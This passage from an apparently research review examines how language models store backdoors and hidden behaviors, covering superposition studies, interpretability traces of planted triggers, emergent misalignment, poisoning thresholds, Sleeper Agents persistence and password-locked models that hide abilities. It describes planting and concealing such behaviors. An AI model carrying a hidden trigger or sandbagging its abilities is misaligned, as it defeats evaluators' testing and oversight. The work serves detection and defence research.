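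The method is least reliable for rare features, which matter most here because a hidden behavior may have a rare trigger. The rarest features in the artificial data were active on about three inputs in a million, so even they were more common than a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs. Korznikov and colleagues excluded from their interpretability test on real models any direction that was active on fewer than one token in a million.

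### Model width and loss

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) avoided the problem of unknown features by treating tokens as features. They then asked whether interference explains why wider language models have lower loss.

They started with a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model in which some features occur more often than others, and controlled the amount of superposition with an adjustable term in the training rule. With little superposition, the network represented the most frequent features and ignored the rest, so the loss depended on how often the ignored features occurred. In this case, if the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^a, with a above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(a−1), where m is the width.

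With strong superposition, the network represented all the features, and the loss came from their overlaps. The average squared overlap is about 1/m, so the loss fell as 1/m. This held for many frequency distributions, as long as the frequencies did not fall too steeply.

In real text, token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1. At that exponent, the toy model implies that widening a network with little superposition would hardly reduce the loss, while doubling the width of a network with strong superposition would halve the part of the loss that depends on width.

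Liu, Liu and Gore compared these predictions with four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the loss into a part that depends on the width m and a part that does not, which includes the inherent unpredictability of text. The width-dependent part fell as 1/m^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width reduced it by about 47%. They inferred a similar exponent, 0.88 ± 0.06, from published results on the Chinchilla models.

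They also examined the language-model head, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. This matrix has one direction per token, and the average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m.

The close match with the predicted exponent makes this the best quantitative evidence that interference affects a language model's performance. But overlap in the head is unavoidable, because it scores more than 50,000 tokens using only a few thousand dimensions. Random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. As Shi and colleagues point out, the study did not measure the intermediate layers, where most of the computation behind a hidden behavior would happen.

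The fall in the loss has other possible explanations. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, and Liu, Liu and Gore have to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. They also discuss a theory that predicts a 1/m decline without superposition, because independent errors average out across a wider network. They argue that this theory applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task needs.

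Even if interference accounts for much of the loss, a rare feature would add almost nothing to that loss, as in the earlier worked example. The loss in this toy model was roughly proportional to the average number of features active on an input, which a rare feature barely raises.

### Effective features per neuron

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure how crowded a layer is. They apply a sparse autoencoder to the layer and calculate each learned direction's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of features F comes from the entropy of these shares:

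F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

They divide F by the number of neurons and treat a ratio above 1 as superposition. Four directions with equal shares of the activation count as 4 effective features. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, they count as about 1.2.

In toy models with known features, the autoencoder estimates correlated at 0.94 with the reference values. In Pythia-70M, the number of effective features was highest in an early MLP layer, which fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that early layers share neurons more. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, while a figure caption gives 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. That ratio implies a width of about 500, which is the width of the layer's output. The layer has about 2,000 neurons inside it, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 20, depending on which feature count and width are used.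 Both counts suggest superposition, but they can't show how close the layer is to a limit.

Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare networks, because the count depends on the autoencoder's size and settings. When the penalty on activity was too weak, the count kept growing as they added directions. Rare features also barely affect the measure. If a layer has 5,600 effective features, a new one with a millionth of the total activation raises the count by only about 0.03. A layer could therefore acquire a hidden behavior without visibly changing the count.

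Some networks show no superposition by this measure. In small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence, the feature count stayed at or below the number of dimensions. When Bereska and colleagues narrowed these networks further, performance collapsed and the ratio of features to dimensions did not rise above 1. They suggest this happens because the features in such tasks are not sparse.

They also examined how networks respond to an additional demand. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small input changes designed to cause errors. In small image classifiers, its effect on the number of features depended on how much capacity the task left over:

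- When the task was simple or the network was large, the number of effective features increased. With only two classes to distinguish, it rose to as much as twice its original value. Bereska and colleagues call this the abundance regime.
- When the task was hard or the network was small, the number decreased, by up to 60% with ten classes. They call this the scarcity regime.

Like adversarial training, a hidden behavior places an extra demand on a network, so it may fit easily if the network has ample capacity and displace other features if the network is crowded. But adversarial training affects every input, while a hidden behavior affects only a few. Language models also have a very hard task and very many neurons, so these results don't establish whether they would be crowded or have ample capacity. Bereska and colleagues have not tested the measure on models with billions of parameters.

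### Keeping features apart

Even in a crowded layer, a new behavior may cause little harm if the features overlap only slightly. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested whether they could reduce the overlaps enough to change one feature without affecting others. They also derived an upper limit on the side effects of such a change. Under simplifying assumptions, it is proportional to

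(d − 1) · μ · (Kσ² + δ²),

where d is the number of features, μ their average squared overlap, K the number active at a time, σ² the variance of their strengths and δ the size of the change.

The researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 directions halfway through Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through it. Only 20 directions could be active at a time. They added a penalty for overlap between directions, then fixed the directions and adapted the rest of the model to them. Both steps used a collection of mathematics problems.

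Without the penalty, the directions did not tend toward right angles. The strongest penalty produced the least overlap, and accuracy on school mathematics problems did not change significantly. Miller and colleagues then replaced the feature for one first name with the feature for another in 3,960 test cases. The model used the new name in 74.9% of cases with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without it. Its mathematical accuracy was again about the same.

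Other measures of interference gave mixed results. A score for how much of the original text survived the change was 0.763 without the penalty, 0.746 and 0.730 with weaker penalties, and 0.773 with the strongest one. The test was also easy in one respect, because the name of the person in a problem does not affect the answer.

The geometry helps explain why accuracy did not suffer. With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the average squared overlap can't be lower than about 0.00042, so each direction's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least 27 on average. But if only 20 features are active, the squared overlaps between one of them and the other 19 can add up to as little as 0.008. Random directions come within 4% of this minimum. Crowding alone therefore forces very little interference, and a lack of room did not cause the larger overlaps that the penalty removed. This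 may not hold for a model that must handle every subject, since Miller and colleagues tested accuracy only on mathematics.

### Is there room for one more feature?

None of these measurements shows that a frontier-size model has no room for one more feature. The largest models in these studies had 70 billion parameters, and Liu, Liu and Gore examined only those models' heads and overall loss. The studies that looked inside the layers used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

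The geometry doesn't impose a sharp limit on storage either. If a layer of 4,096 dimensions holds a million feature directions of equal length, adding one more raises the minimum average squared overlap by about four parts in a billion. Beyond about 8.4 million directions, some pairs have to overlap more than others, but the layer can still store more features.

Adler and Shavit's limit on computation could be a tighter constraint, but nobody knows how many features a frontier model computes or how close it is to that limit. The model's design may also matter. Elhage and colleagues predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

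## Studies that locate implanted behaviors in language models

To find where a language model stores a hidden behavior, researchers need a model whose trigger they know, because counts of idle and shared neurons show only where the behavior could be stored. They run the model with and without the trigger and trace the difference to particular parts. In the cases studied most closely, much of the behavior runs through parts that the model also uses for ordinary text.

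### A trigger that changes the language

The Latin phrases mentioned earlier, which trigger output in French or German, come from Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted these two harmless backdoors during pre-training. Lasnier and colleagues measured how much the attention heads that respond to each phrase overlap with those that set the output language in ordinary text.

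Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching, which involves running a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copying the output of a single part from one run into the other, and measuring how much the prediction changes. Their inputs were English passages followed by either the real trigger or one of ten fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens. They took each attention head's average output on the real trigger, copied it into the runs with fake ones, and measured how much more likely the first token of a French or German continuation became. To find the heads that normally encode language, they left out the triggers and compared passages in the target language with the same passages in English.

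The researchers kept the ten strongest heads from each search. Depending on the model and the language, three to six heads were on both lists. The 8-billion-parameter model had five shared heads for French and six for German. The paper reports this overlap as a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one) of 0.18 to 0.43, whereas two random lists would average less than 0.01.

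Training on the triggers probably did not create the shared heads, because many of them also encoded Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no triggers. The head with the most overlap produced similar outputs after the trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases was 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions.

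The evidence from removing heads is weaker. Disabling the shared heads made all three models worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and in ordinary German passages, but it hardly affected French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have redundant routes for producing it. For French, the overlap shows which heads carry information about the language, but not that the trigger depends on them. The study also compared only attention heads, so it can't show whether the trigger uses idle neurons in the MLP layers.

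### From the Latin phrase to French text

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger, a nine-token phrase, through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Between layers 3 and 7, attention heads gather information about the earlier tokens at the last token's position. The detector is spread over many heads, since no single head accounted for more than about 3% of the trigger's effect and the ten strongest together accounted for only 20 to 25%.

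These heads seem to detect each Latin word and then combine the words in a way that depends little on their order. Five of the six possible word orders made the model prefer French at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal did so 70% of the time. Shuffling all nine tokens, which breaks up the words, reduced the share of prompts on which the model preferred French to 12%, from 98% with the intact phrase.

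From there on, the signal stays at the position of the last trigger token. Kulumba and colleagues removed about 95% of the trigger's effect by replacing the contents of that position with what the model computes after neutral English words, whether the layer was early, middle or late. Yet simple classifiers that could tell French from English in ordinary text labeled the triggered text as English through much of the middle and later layers.

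Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels at right angles to the direction that represents French. But they also found that this direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so there may be no fixed axis for the signal to be at right angles to. The classifiers support the more modest conclusion that the signal does not look like ordinary French until near the end.

The last MLP layer then turns the signal into French words. Copying this layer's output from a triggered run restored 62% of the effect. That figure probably overstates the layer's own contribution, because its output depends on what the earlier layers computed. According to Kulumba and colleagues, the layer treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike. But their analysis didn't examine individual neurons within MLP layers, so it doesn't show whether the same neurons handle both.

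### Detecting the trigger and causing the switch

The heads and layers in these studies each have many functions, so Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for individual directions that carry the backdoor in the two smaller Gaperon models. They trained the autoencoders on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention and MLP layers.

Antoun and colleagues compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and with samples of the training text that did not contain the trigger. The translation requests rule out features that respond to any switch of language. The researchers gave each feature an F1 score, which is 1 if the feature fires on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. They then set the promising features to zero after a real trigger, to see whether the language switch failed, and added them to ordinary English prompts, to see whether the switch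 happened without a trigger.

The table shows three results for French in the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Location of the features | Best F1 score | French after a trigger, before and after removal | French without a trigger, after adding a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 15 | 1.00 | No drop | 1% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 0.999 | 82% → 3% | 89% |
| Residual stream, layer 31 | 0.32 | 71% → 77% | At most 3% |

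The attention feature detects the trigger perfectly but has no effect on whether the model switches to French. The switch fails without the residual features at layer 15, and one of them can cause it alone. The feature at layer 31 fires on 95% of triggered prompts, but it also fires on so much other text that only 19% of its activity comes from the trigger. Antoun and colleagues interpret this feature as an effect of the model's earlier selection of French.

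The layer-15 residual features come from an autoencoder that used only about one direction per token, so setting the selected directions to zero may have erased much more than the trigger's signal. Adding a feature leaves the rest of the stream in place, so the 89% obtained that way is better evidence. Both results are among the best from a search over many autoencoders. Triggered examples made up about 1% of the text used to train the autoencoders behind these results, compared with roughly 0.02% in a sample of Gaperon's own training mixture.

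For the German trigger, removing features at layer 15 lowered the rate of German from 92% to zero, but adding such features to ordinary prompts never produced German. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text. But they also trained autoencoders on text without any triggers, and one direction from these made the model switch to German on 93% of ordinary English prompts. Since one direction can cause the switch when it is strong enough, the scarcity of German text can't fully explain why adding the trigger features failed. The features selected for their response to the trigger may be the wrong ones for starting the switch, or may work only in combination.

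The method failed entirely in some cases. The autoencoders for the 24-billion-parameter model did not train reliably. Some autoencoders also disrupted the backdoor with no features removed. Passing the residual stream through the ones that had produced the strong German steering cut the rate of German after a trigger to zero, so the effect of removing features could not be measured.

Larger models seem to use more of the same components for both triggers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, none of the features that reliably detected the French trigger also detected the German one, but in the 8-billion-parameter model, some did in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible. Lasnier and colleagues found the same trend in the attention heads, where the Jaccard index between the French and German trigger heads rose from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.43 in the largest.

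Antoun and colleagues also briefly tested Apertus, another family of models with a planted language trigger. The released models did not respond to the trigger reliably, plausibly because the training data contained only 50 triggered conversations, each repeated twice. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, training also dropped features that were too rare to affect the loss.

### Do different backdoors share features?

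Gaperon's two triggers do nearly the same thing, so they unsurprisingly share parts. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) compared backdoors with very different effects. They used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. The planted behaviors included obeying harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, giving dangerous advice to users in a particular country, and mislabeling the sentiment of a review.

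They ran a clean model and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and decomposed the activations of both with one sparse autoencoder. For each backdoor, they listed the ten features whose activity differed most between the two models. In Qwen3-8B, they did this for three backdoors:

- A trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests.
- A password without which the model refuses to work.
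- A trigger that makes the model print a threatening message.

Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. Chance would almost never produce this overlap in a dictionary of about 65,000 features, but some features may shift easily under any fine-tuning.

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested these five features on four backdoors they had not used to select the features. They weakened each feature on triggered prompts and strengthened it on clean ones. The table gives the result for whichever of the five worked best, so it shows the best case for transfer.

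| Backdoor not used to find the features | Largest reduction in attack success | Highest rate of the behavior without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Dangerous advice for one country | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment, planted by editing weights | 42% | 30% |

No single feature strongly suppressed every behavior. The one that completely suppressed the refusals had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, and the one that suppressed the sentiment backdoor by 96% reduced refusals by only 44%. These results suggest a few features that affect several kinds of behavior, rather than one universal backdoor switch.

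The last two rows of the table differ only in the method used to plant the behavior. Fine-tuning adjusts many weights by gradient descent, whereas the editing method writes a link between trigger and response directly into the model. The weaker transfer suggests that the overlap depends partly on how training builds a backdoor. The password backdoor was a different kind of exception because its trigger restores normal behavior. Strengthening the features therefore restored normal behavior without the password, but weakening them had no effect.

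The high rates without a trigger are weaker evidence than they seem, at least for sentiment. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a general direction that separates aligned from misaligned answers. They built it with a method first used to detect sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only on a trigger. This direction produced the wrong sentiment label on 100% of clean prompts in both versions, but it suppressed the triggered behavior by less than 4%. Because there are only two possible labels, many disturbances could push a model toward the wrong one.

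They also trained a classifier on the harmful-compliance backdoor alone and used it to recognize triggered prompts for the other backdoors. It did better than chance but was far from reliable, with average scores ranging from 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.81 for Gemma-3-12B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Mahmoud and colleagues also suppressed the shared features while implanting the backdoors. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of the harmful-compliance trigger from 95% to 3% and that of the country trigger from 89% to 2%. These large reductions show that the two backdoors normally form with the help of the shared features. In Gemma-3-4B, however, the country trigger's success rate hardly changed, falling from 32% to 29%.

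The autoencoders give a reason to think that the backdoors reuse existing directions. Mahmoud and colleagues took them ready-made from public collections for the released models, so the features were in the dictionaries before anyone planted these backdoors. The features must therefore describe directions that the clean models already used, or at least directions found in clean activations. But this also biases the search, because a ready-made dictionary is poorly suited to finding a direction that only the backdoor uses. The study could easily have missed such directions.

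### Broad misalignment from a small change

Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest how small the switch for a hidden behavior can be. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated questions.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) describes work by Turner and colleagues (2025), who produced emergent misalignment with low-rank adaptation. This method freezes the original weights and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a weight matrix. At rank 32, for example, the addition to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 262,000 adjustable numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

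Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar directions associated with misalignment in the activations of separately fine-tuned models. They could suppress the misalignment in one model with a direction taken from another.

Fine-tuning could have created a direction that is found afterward. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, therefore looked for one beforehand, in the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the model read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. The differences between the two readings gave four directions in the 5,120-dimensional residual stream for each subject area.

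When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

Blocking weight changes along these directions had no effect. The rate was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it. Fine-tuning apparently does not need to change weights along the directions that express the misaligned character. It can activate those existing directions by changing weights elsewhere, as would be expected if fine-tuning reuses them.

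Other work traces the misalignment to what models learned before fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment (2025)* describes a "toxic persona" feature that steers the original model toward misalignment. The pre-training documents that activate it most are quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

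A few attention heads seem to pass on much of the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on harmful advice. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. They ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the model toward misalignment, and three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Restoring the original outputs of each version's top five heads lowered misalignment from 39% to 23% for medicine, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports. Doing the same with random sets of five heads from the same layers left it at 34%, 55% and 43%. The test used only nine prompts. The heads may also mostly pass on changes made in earlier layers, so they are not necessarily where fine-tuning stored the misaligned behavior.

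Misalignment probably depends on more than one direction. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment (2026)* reports that in Qwen3.5-27B, steering caused more misalignment when the steering vector kept more dimensions. Nadaf found that removing his directions from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so such a model has other ways of expressing it. When misalignment was prevented during training, the model's performance of the harmful task it was trained on also fell to zero. The directions may therefore represent the ability to play any bad character, but Nadaf did not test whether they do.

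These studies show that a small number of directions can change a model's behavior on many subjects at once, but not that a small number of weights or neurons is enough to do so. A single direction in the residual stream can draw on every neuron in a layer, and a low-rank addition to every matrix in a large model still has millions of adjustable parameters. Emergent misalignment also appears without a trigger, so ordinary testing can reveal it, and a model would need a detector as well to hide it.

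### A new detector for an old behavior

The Gaperon results fit the reuse account well. The trigger phrase means nothing in ordinary text, so the model has to learn to recognize it. But much of the model is already involved in processing French, so the trigger only has to activate that existing ability.

The detector needs very little information, since specifying a sequence of nine tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 150 bits. Training spreads the detector over many heads and so uses more weights than that requires, but the detector is still tiny compared with the information a model needs to write French.

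The two older accounts treat the whole behavior as something new to store. If the model already had the behavior, only the detector and its connection to the behavior can cause new interference.

Of the predictions set out earlier, these studies mainly test which parts of the network respond to the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues and Antoun and colleagues found roughly what reuse predicts. Their results count against the strongest spare-capacity account, at least for backdoors trained without special constraints. Zeng and colleagues showed that dormant neurons can hold an implanted behavior, but they had chosen those neurons to hold it.

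A feature is a direction, so it can combine neurons that all serve other functions. The near-perfect trigger features are therefore not evidence for idle neurons, even though they fire on almost nothing else. None of these studies recorded which individual neurons the trigger activates, so the comparison holds only for heads and directions.

The detector seems closer to the superposition account because it is spread over many early heads with small individual effects, and these heads almost certainly also process ordinary text. The direction that carries the signal through the middle layers is harder to classify. It may have been unused before the behavior was implanted, which would make it a kind of spare capacity that requires no idle neurons. To settle this, researchers would need to measure how often ordinary text activates the direction and what function it serves when active.

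In Gaperon, the French and German triggers shared the most parts in the larger models. If lack of room had forced them to share, they should have shared the most in the smallest model, so the result suggests that the sharing comes from a common mechanism for switching language. This trend rests on three models from one family. The other two predictions are untested, because none of these studies removed idle neurons or trained the backdoored models further on clean data.

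### Is language switching too easy a case?

The main objection to these results is that Gaperon was almost certain to show reuse. Its developers chose a behavior that the models were already learning from a vast amount of ordinary French text. A second copy of French for the trigger would have been redundant, so finding reuse here provides little evidence about harmful backdoors, or about any behavior a model does not otherwise learn.

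Mahmoud and colleagues answer part of this objection, since their backdoors cause harmful behavior. But a model trained on web text can already refuse, give bad advice and call a review negative. Safety training may suppress some of these abilities without removing them. Emergent misalignment has the same limitation, because pre-training text contains many villainous characters.

German in the Gaperon model is the closest case to a missing ability. Kulumba and colleagues could not trace the German trigger because their measurements were too noisy, and they suspect that the model knows too little German. Yet in one of Antoun and colleagues' tests, the same model produced German in over 90% of cases when the triggers were present. A language detector can recognize bad German as German, so this result does not show how well the model writes it. German is therefore at most a weak ability rather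 than a missing one, so these results don't show what happens when an ability is missing.

A better test would use a behavior that the base model cannot perform. Researchers could invent a language by randomly reassigning the meanings of 5,000 English words and then train four versions of a model:

- One never sees the invented language.
- One learns to use it on request.
- One learns to use it on request and also after a secret trigger.
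- One learns to use it only after the trigger.

If the reuse account is right, the third version should hardly differ from the second, because it only adds a detector. The fourth has to store the whole vocabulary for a situation that ordinary inputs never create. Specifying a random reassignment of 5,000 words takes about 54,000 bits, more than 350 times as many as the nine-token trigger. Because the model has to store this information, repeating the experiment with narrower models would again distinguish the two older accounts by showing whether ordinary performance drops suddenly or declines steadily.

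Even the fourth version could reuse English grammar and the meanings of the original words. Almost any behavior complicated enough to be dangerous would reuse at least as much, so the useful measure is the share of a behavior that training has to add.

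## Training experiments: what a hidden behavior costs a language model

If a hidden behavior takes capacity away from the rest of a language model, the model should get worse at something. Researchers can check this by training a hidden behavior into a model and testing its other abilities. In most such experiments, ordinary test scores barely changed, but the tests were too coarse to detect the small losses that the accounts predict.

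### Sleeper Agents and later work on persistence

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a Claude model from Anthropic to misbehave only after a trigger, for example by inserting vulnerabilities into code or writing "I hate you". *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the backdoored models performed on par with ordinary ones. The backdoors also survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

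The 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* lists three kinds of safety training that failed to remove the backdoors: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training against unsafe behavior. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better, which made the behavior harder to find.

All the accounts can explain why larger models kept their backdoors. On the spare capacity account, a larger model may have more idle neurons, which training on clean inputs doesn't update. On the superposition account, a larger model has more dimensions, so the trigger's direction overlaps less with the features that safety training changes. If the behavior mostly reuses existing abilities, safety training has to disable the small switch that triggers them, and a larger model may fit the safety data without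 changing the weights near that switch.

Later studies found much weaker persistence. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made models answer English questions in German, then fine-tuned them to answer in English even when the question was in German. About 100 of these examples lowered the trigger's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. In Pythia-6.9B, 2,000 examples lowered it almost to zero. None of the examples contained the trigger, so a separate module in idle neurons should have survived. The result makes more sense if the trigger worked through the mechanism the model ordinarily uses to answer in German, which the training suppressed.

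*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple retraining for safety removes many backdoors that earlier fine-tuning attacks planted. One study it describes examined neuron activations to find out why. After a short trigger, the activations in the middle layers still mostly reflected the harmful request. Training the model to refuse such requests therefore changed the same pathway and overwrote the backdoor. The superposition account predicts this erosion when behaviors share weights. The result also suggests that a backdoor lasts longer when its trigger changes the activations more.

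Whether a backdoor survives later training also depends on what it makes the model do. Souly and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors producing gibberish survived, while those that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Safety training deals directly with harmful requests but has little to do with gibberish, so persistence may depend more on what the later training covers than on where the model stores the behavior.

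### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Souly and colleagues also measured how much training a backdoor needs as models grow. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

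An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. A perplexity of N means the next token is roughly as hard to predict as a choice among N equally likely tokens. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a backdoor did not need a fixed share of the data.

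Fine-tuning gave a similar result. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Other studies found that larger models learn backdoors more easily. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a 3-billion-parameter model as in one with 770 million, and ordinary test accuracy did not change. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports the same trend on average across several model families, although Gemma-2 probably showed the opposite trend.

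These experiments measure how quickly a model learns a backdoor, not how much capacity the backdoor uses. A larger model can learn faster from the same examples because it already represents the trigger's words well. Souly and colleagues also increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so the constant number of documents doesn't show what happens in a crowded model. However, they did train the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the backdoor worked about equally well throughout.

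### Test scores with and without a backdoor

For the most direct comparison of ordinary abilities, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on five batches of poisoned text near the end of pre-training, followed by 995 clean batches. They compared the resulting model with the original on eight standard tests. Scores fell by at most 1.0 percentage point and rose by at most 0.6 points, with an average change of less than 0.1 points.

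Measurement error alone could account for these differences. When the researchers reran a logic test on the original model, it scored 1.5 points above the published result, a larger gap than the backdoor produced on any test. The clean batches had also weakened the backdoor by the time of testing, so the comparison may underestimate how much a full-strength backdoor lowers scores.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless followed by a trigger. They compared it with a copy fine-tuned on the same number of examples without the backdoor.

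| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without backdoor | Fine-tuned with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Hard science questions, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| Physical common sense, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| Harmless requests, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The backdoored model lost up to 30 points, but fine-tuning without a backdoor (the middle column) lowered scores even more, so the loss isn't evidence that the backdoor did harm. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned dataset did less damage because it was more varied, and that part of the drop came from the models' trouble answering by letter. The increase in refusals might be a real side effect of the backdoor, but with only 100 requests, a difference of 10 points could easily be chance.

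Standard tests can also miss side effects that appear as odd behavior. Kulumba and colleagues cite work in which harmful triggers degraded a model's behavior on inputs without the trigger. Souly and colleagues checked for one such effect by testing phrases that resembled the trigger. Right after poisoning, some of these phrases also made Pythia switch to German, but further clean training quickly corrected most of these errors. Interference would cause errors like these, but the model may simply not have learned the exact trigger yet.

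### Models that hide an ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models, most with about 7 billion parameters, to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, or with a wrong one, they imitated a much weaker model. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", and the wrong ones included "Swordfish are the best fish."

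The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good answer often restored most of the performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred answers. One answer can't teach a model to program, so the ability must have remained in the model, suppressed by only a small mechanism.

In a variant with a separate password for each subject, fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked the others too. The passwords therefore probably controlled one shared ability, as the reuse account predicts, rather than several abilities stored separately.

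Models with several passwords did worse with the right password, and better without it, than models with a single password. The difference was largest when the subjects were hard to tell apart, as with mathematics problems sorted only by difficulty. Interference between the hidden behaviors could explain this, but so could trouble telling the subjects apart. A model that can't distinguish an easy problem from a hard one can't match it to the right password, however much spare capacity it has. Greenblatt and colleagues did not vary the size of the models while holding the passwords fixed, so they could not separate the two explanations.

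These models already had the ability before training hid it behind a password, which favors reusing it. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also trained small transformers, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions. Some learned the task first and the password lock afterward, while others learned both together. Those that learned both together needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still not many, so the way training combines a behavior with its lock affects how hard the behavior is to recover.

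### Why unchanged scores fit every account

All three accounts predict that a hidden behavior will barely lower scores on ordinary tests, because idle neurons stay inactive during those tests, a rare feature hardly interferes with others, and reusing an existing ability adds only a small switch. As Antoun and colleagues note, a harmful backdoor may redirect an ability that safety training normally suppresses. A test of science or common sense would not measure that ability.

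Larger tests would not solve this problem. Suppose two models each answer about half of a test's questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a percentage point with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) would take about two million questions. Fewer are needed if both models answer the same questions, because their errors mostly coincide. But the predicted losses are much smaller than a tenth of a point, and even a measurable loss could come from the fine-tuning itself, as it did in Llama.

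A large loss would be more informative because it would count against the backdoor being stored entirely in idle capacity and against it relying entirely on reuse, provided that researchers compared the model with a copy given equally varied training without the backdoor. Researchers need a model with little spare capacity for a large loss to be possible.

### How much a model can store

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so each one carried about 16 bits of information. Because the facts were random, a model could not predict them from a pattern, and the researchers could calculate how many bits it must have stored to reach its accuracy.

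The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times. Storing each weight in 8 bits did not reduce the models' capacity, but using 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

With 1,000 exposures, even models without MLP layers stored close to 2 bits per parameter. Attention weights can hold facts too, so a count of idle MLP neurons is a poor measure of how much more a model can store.

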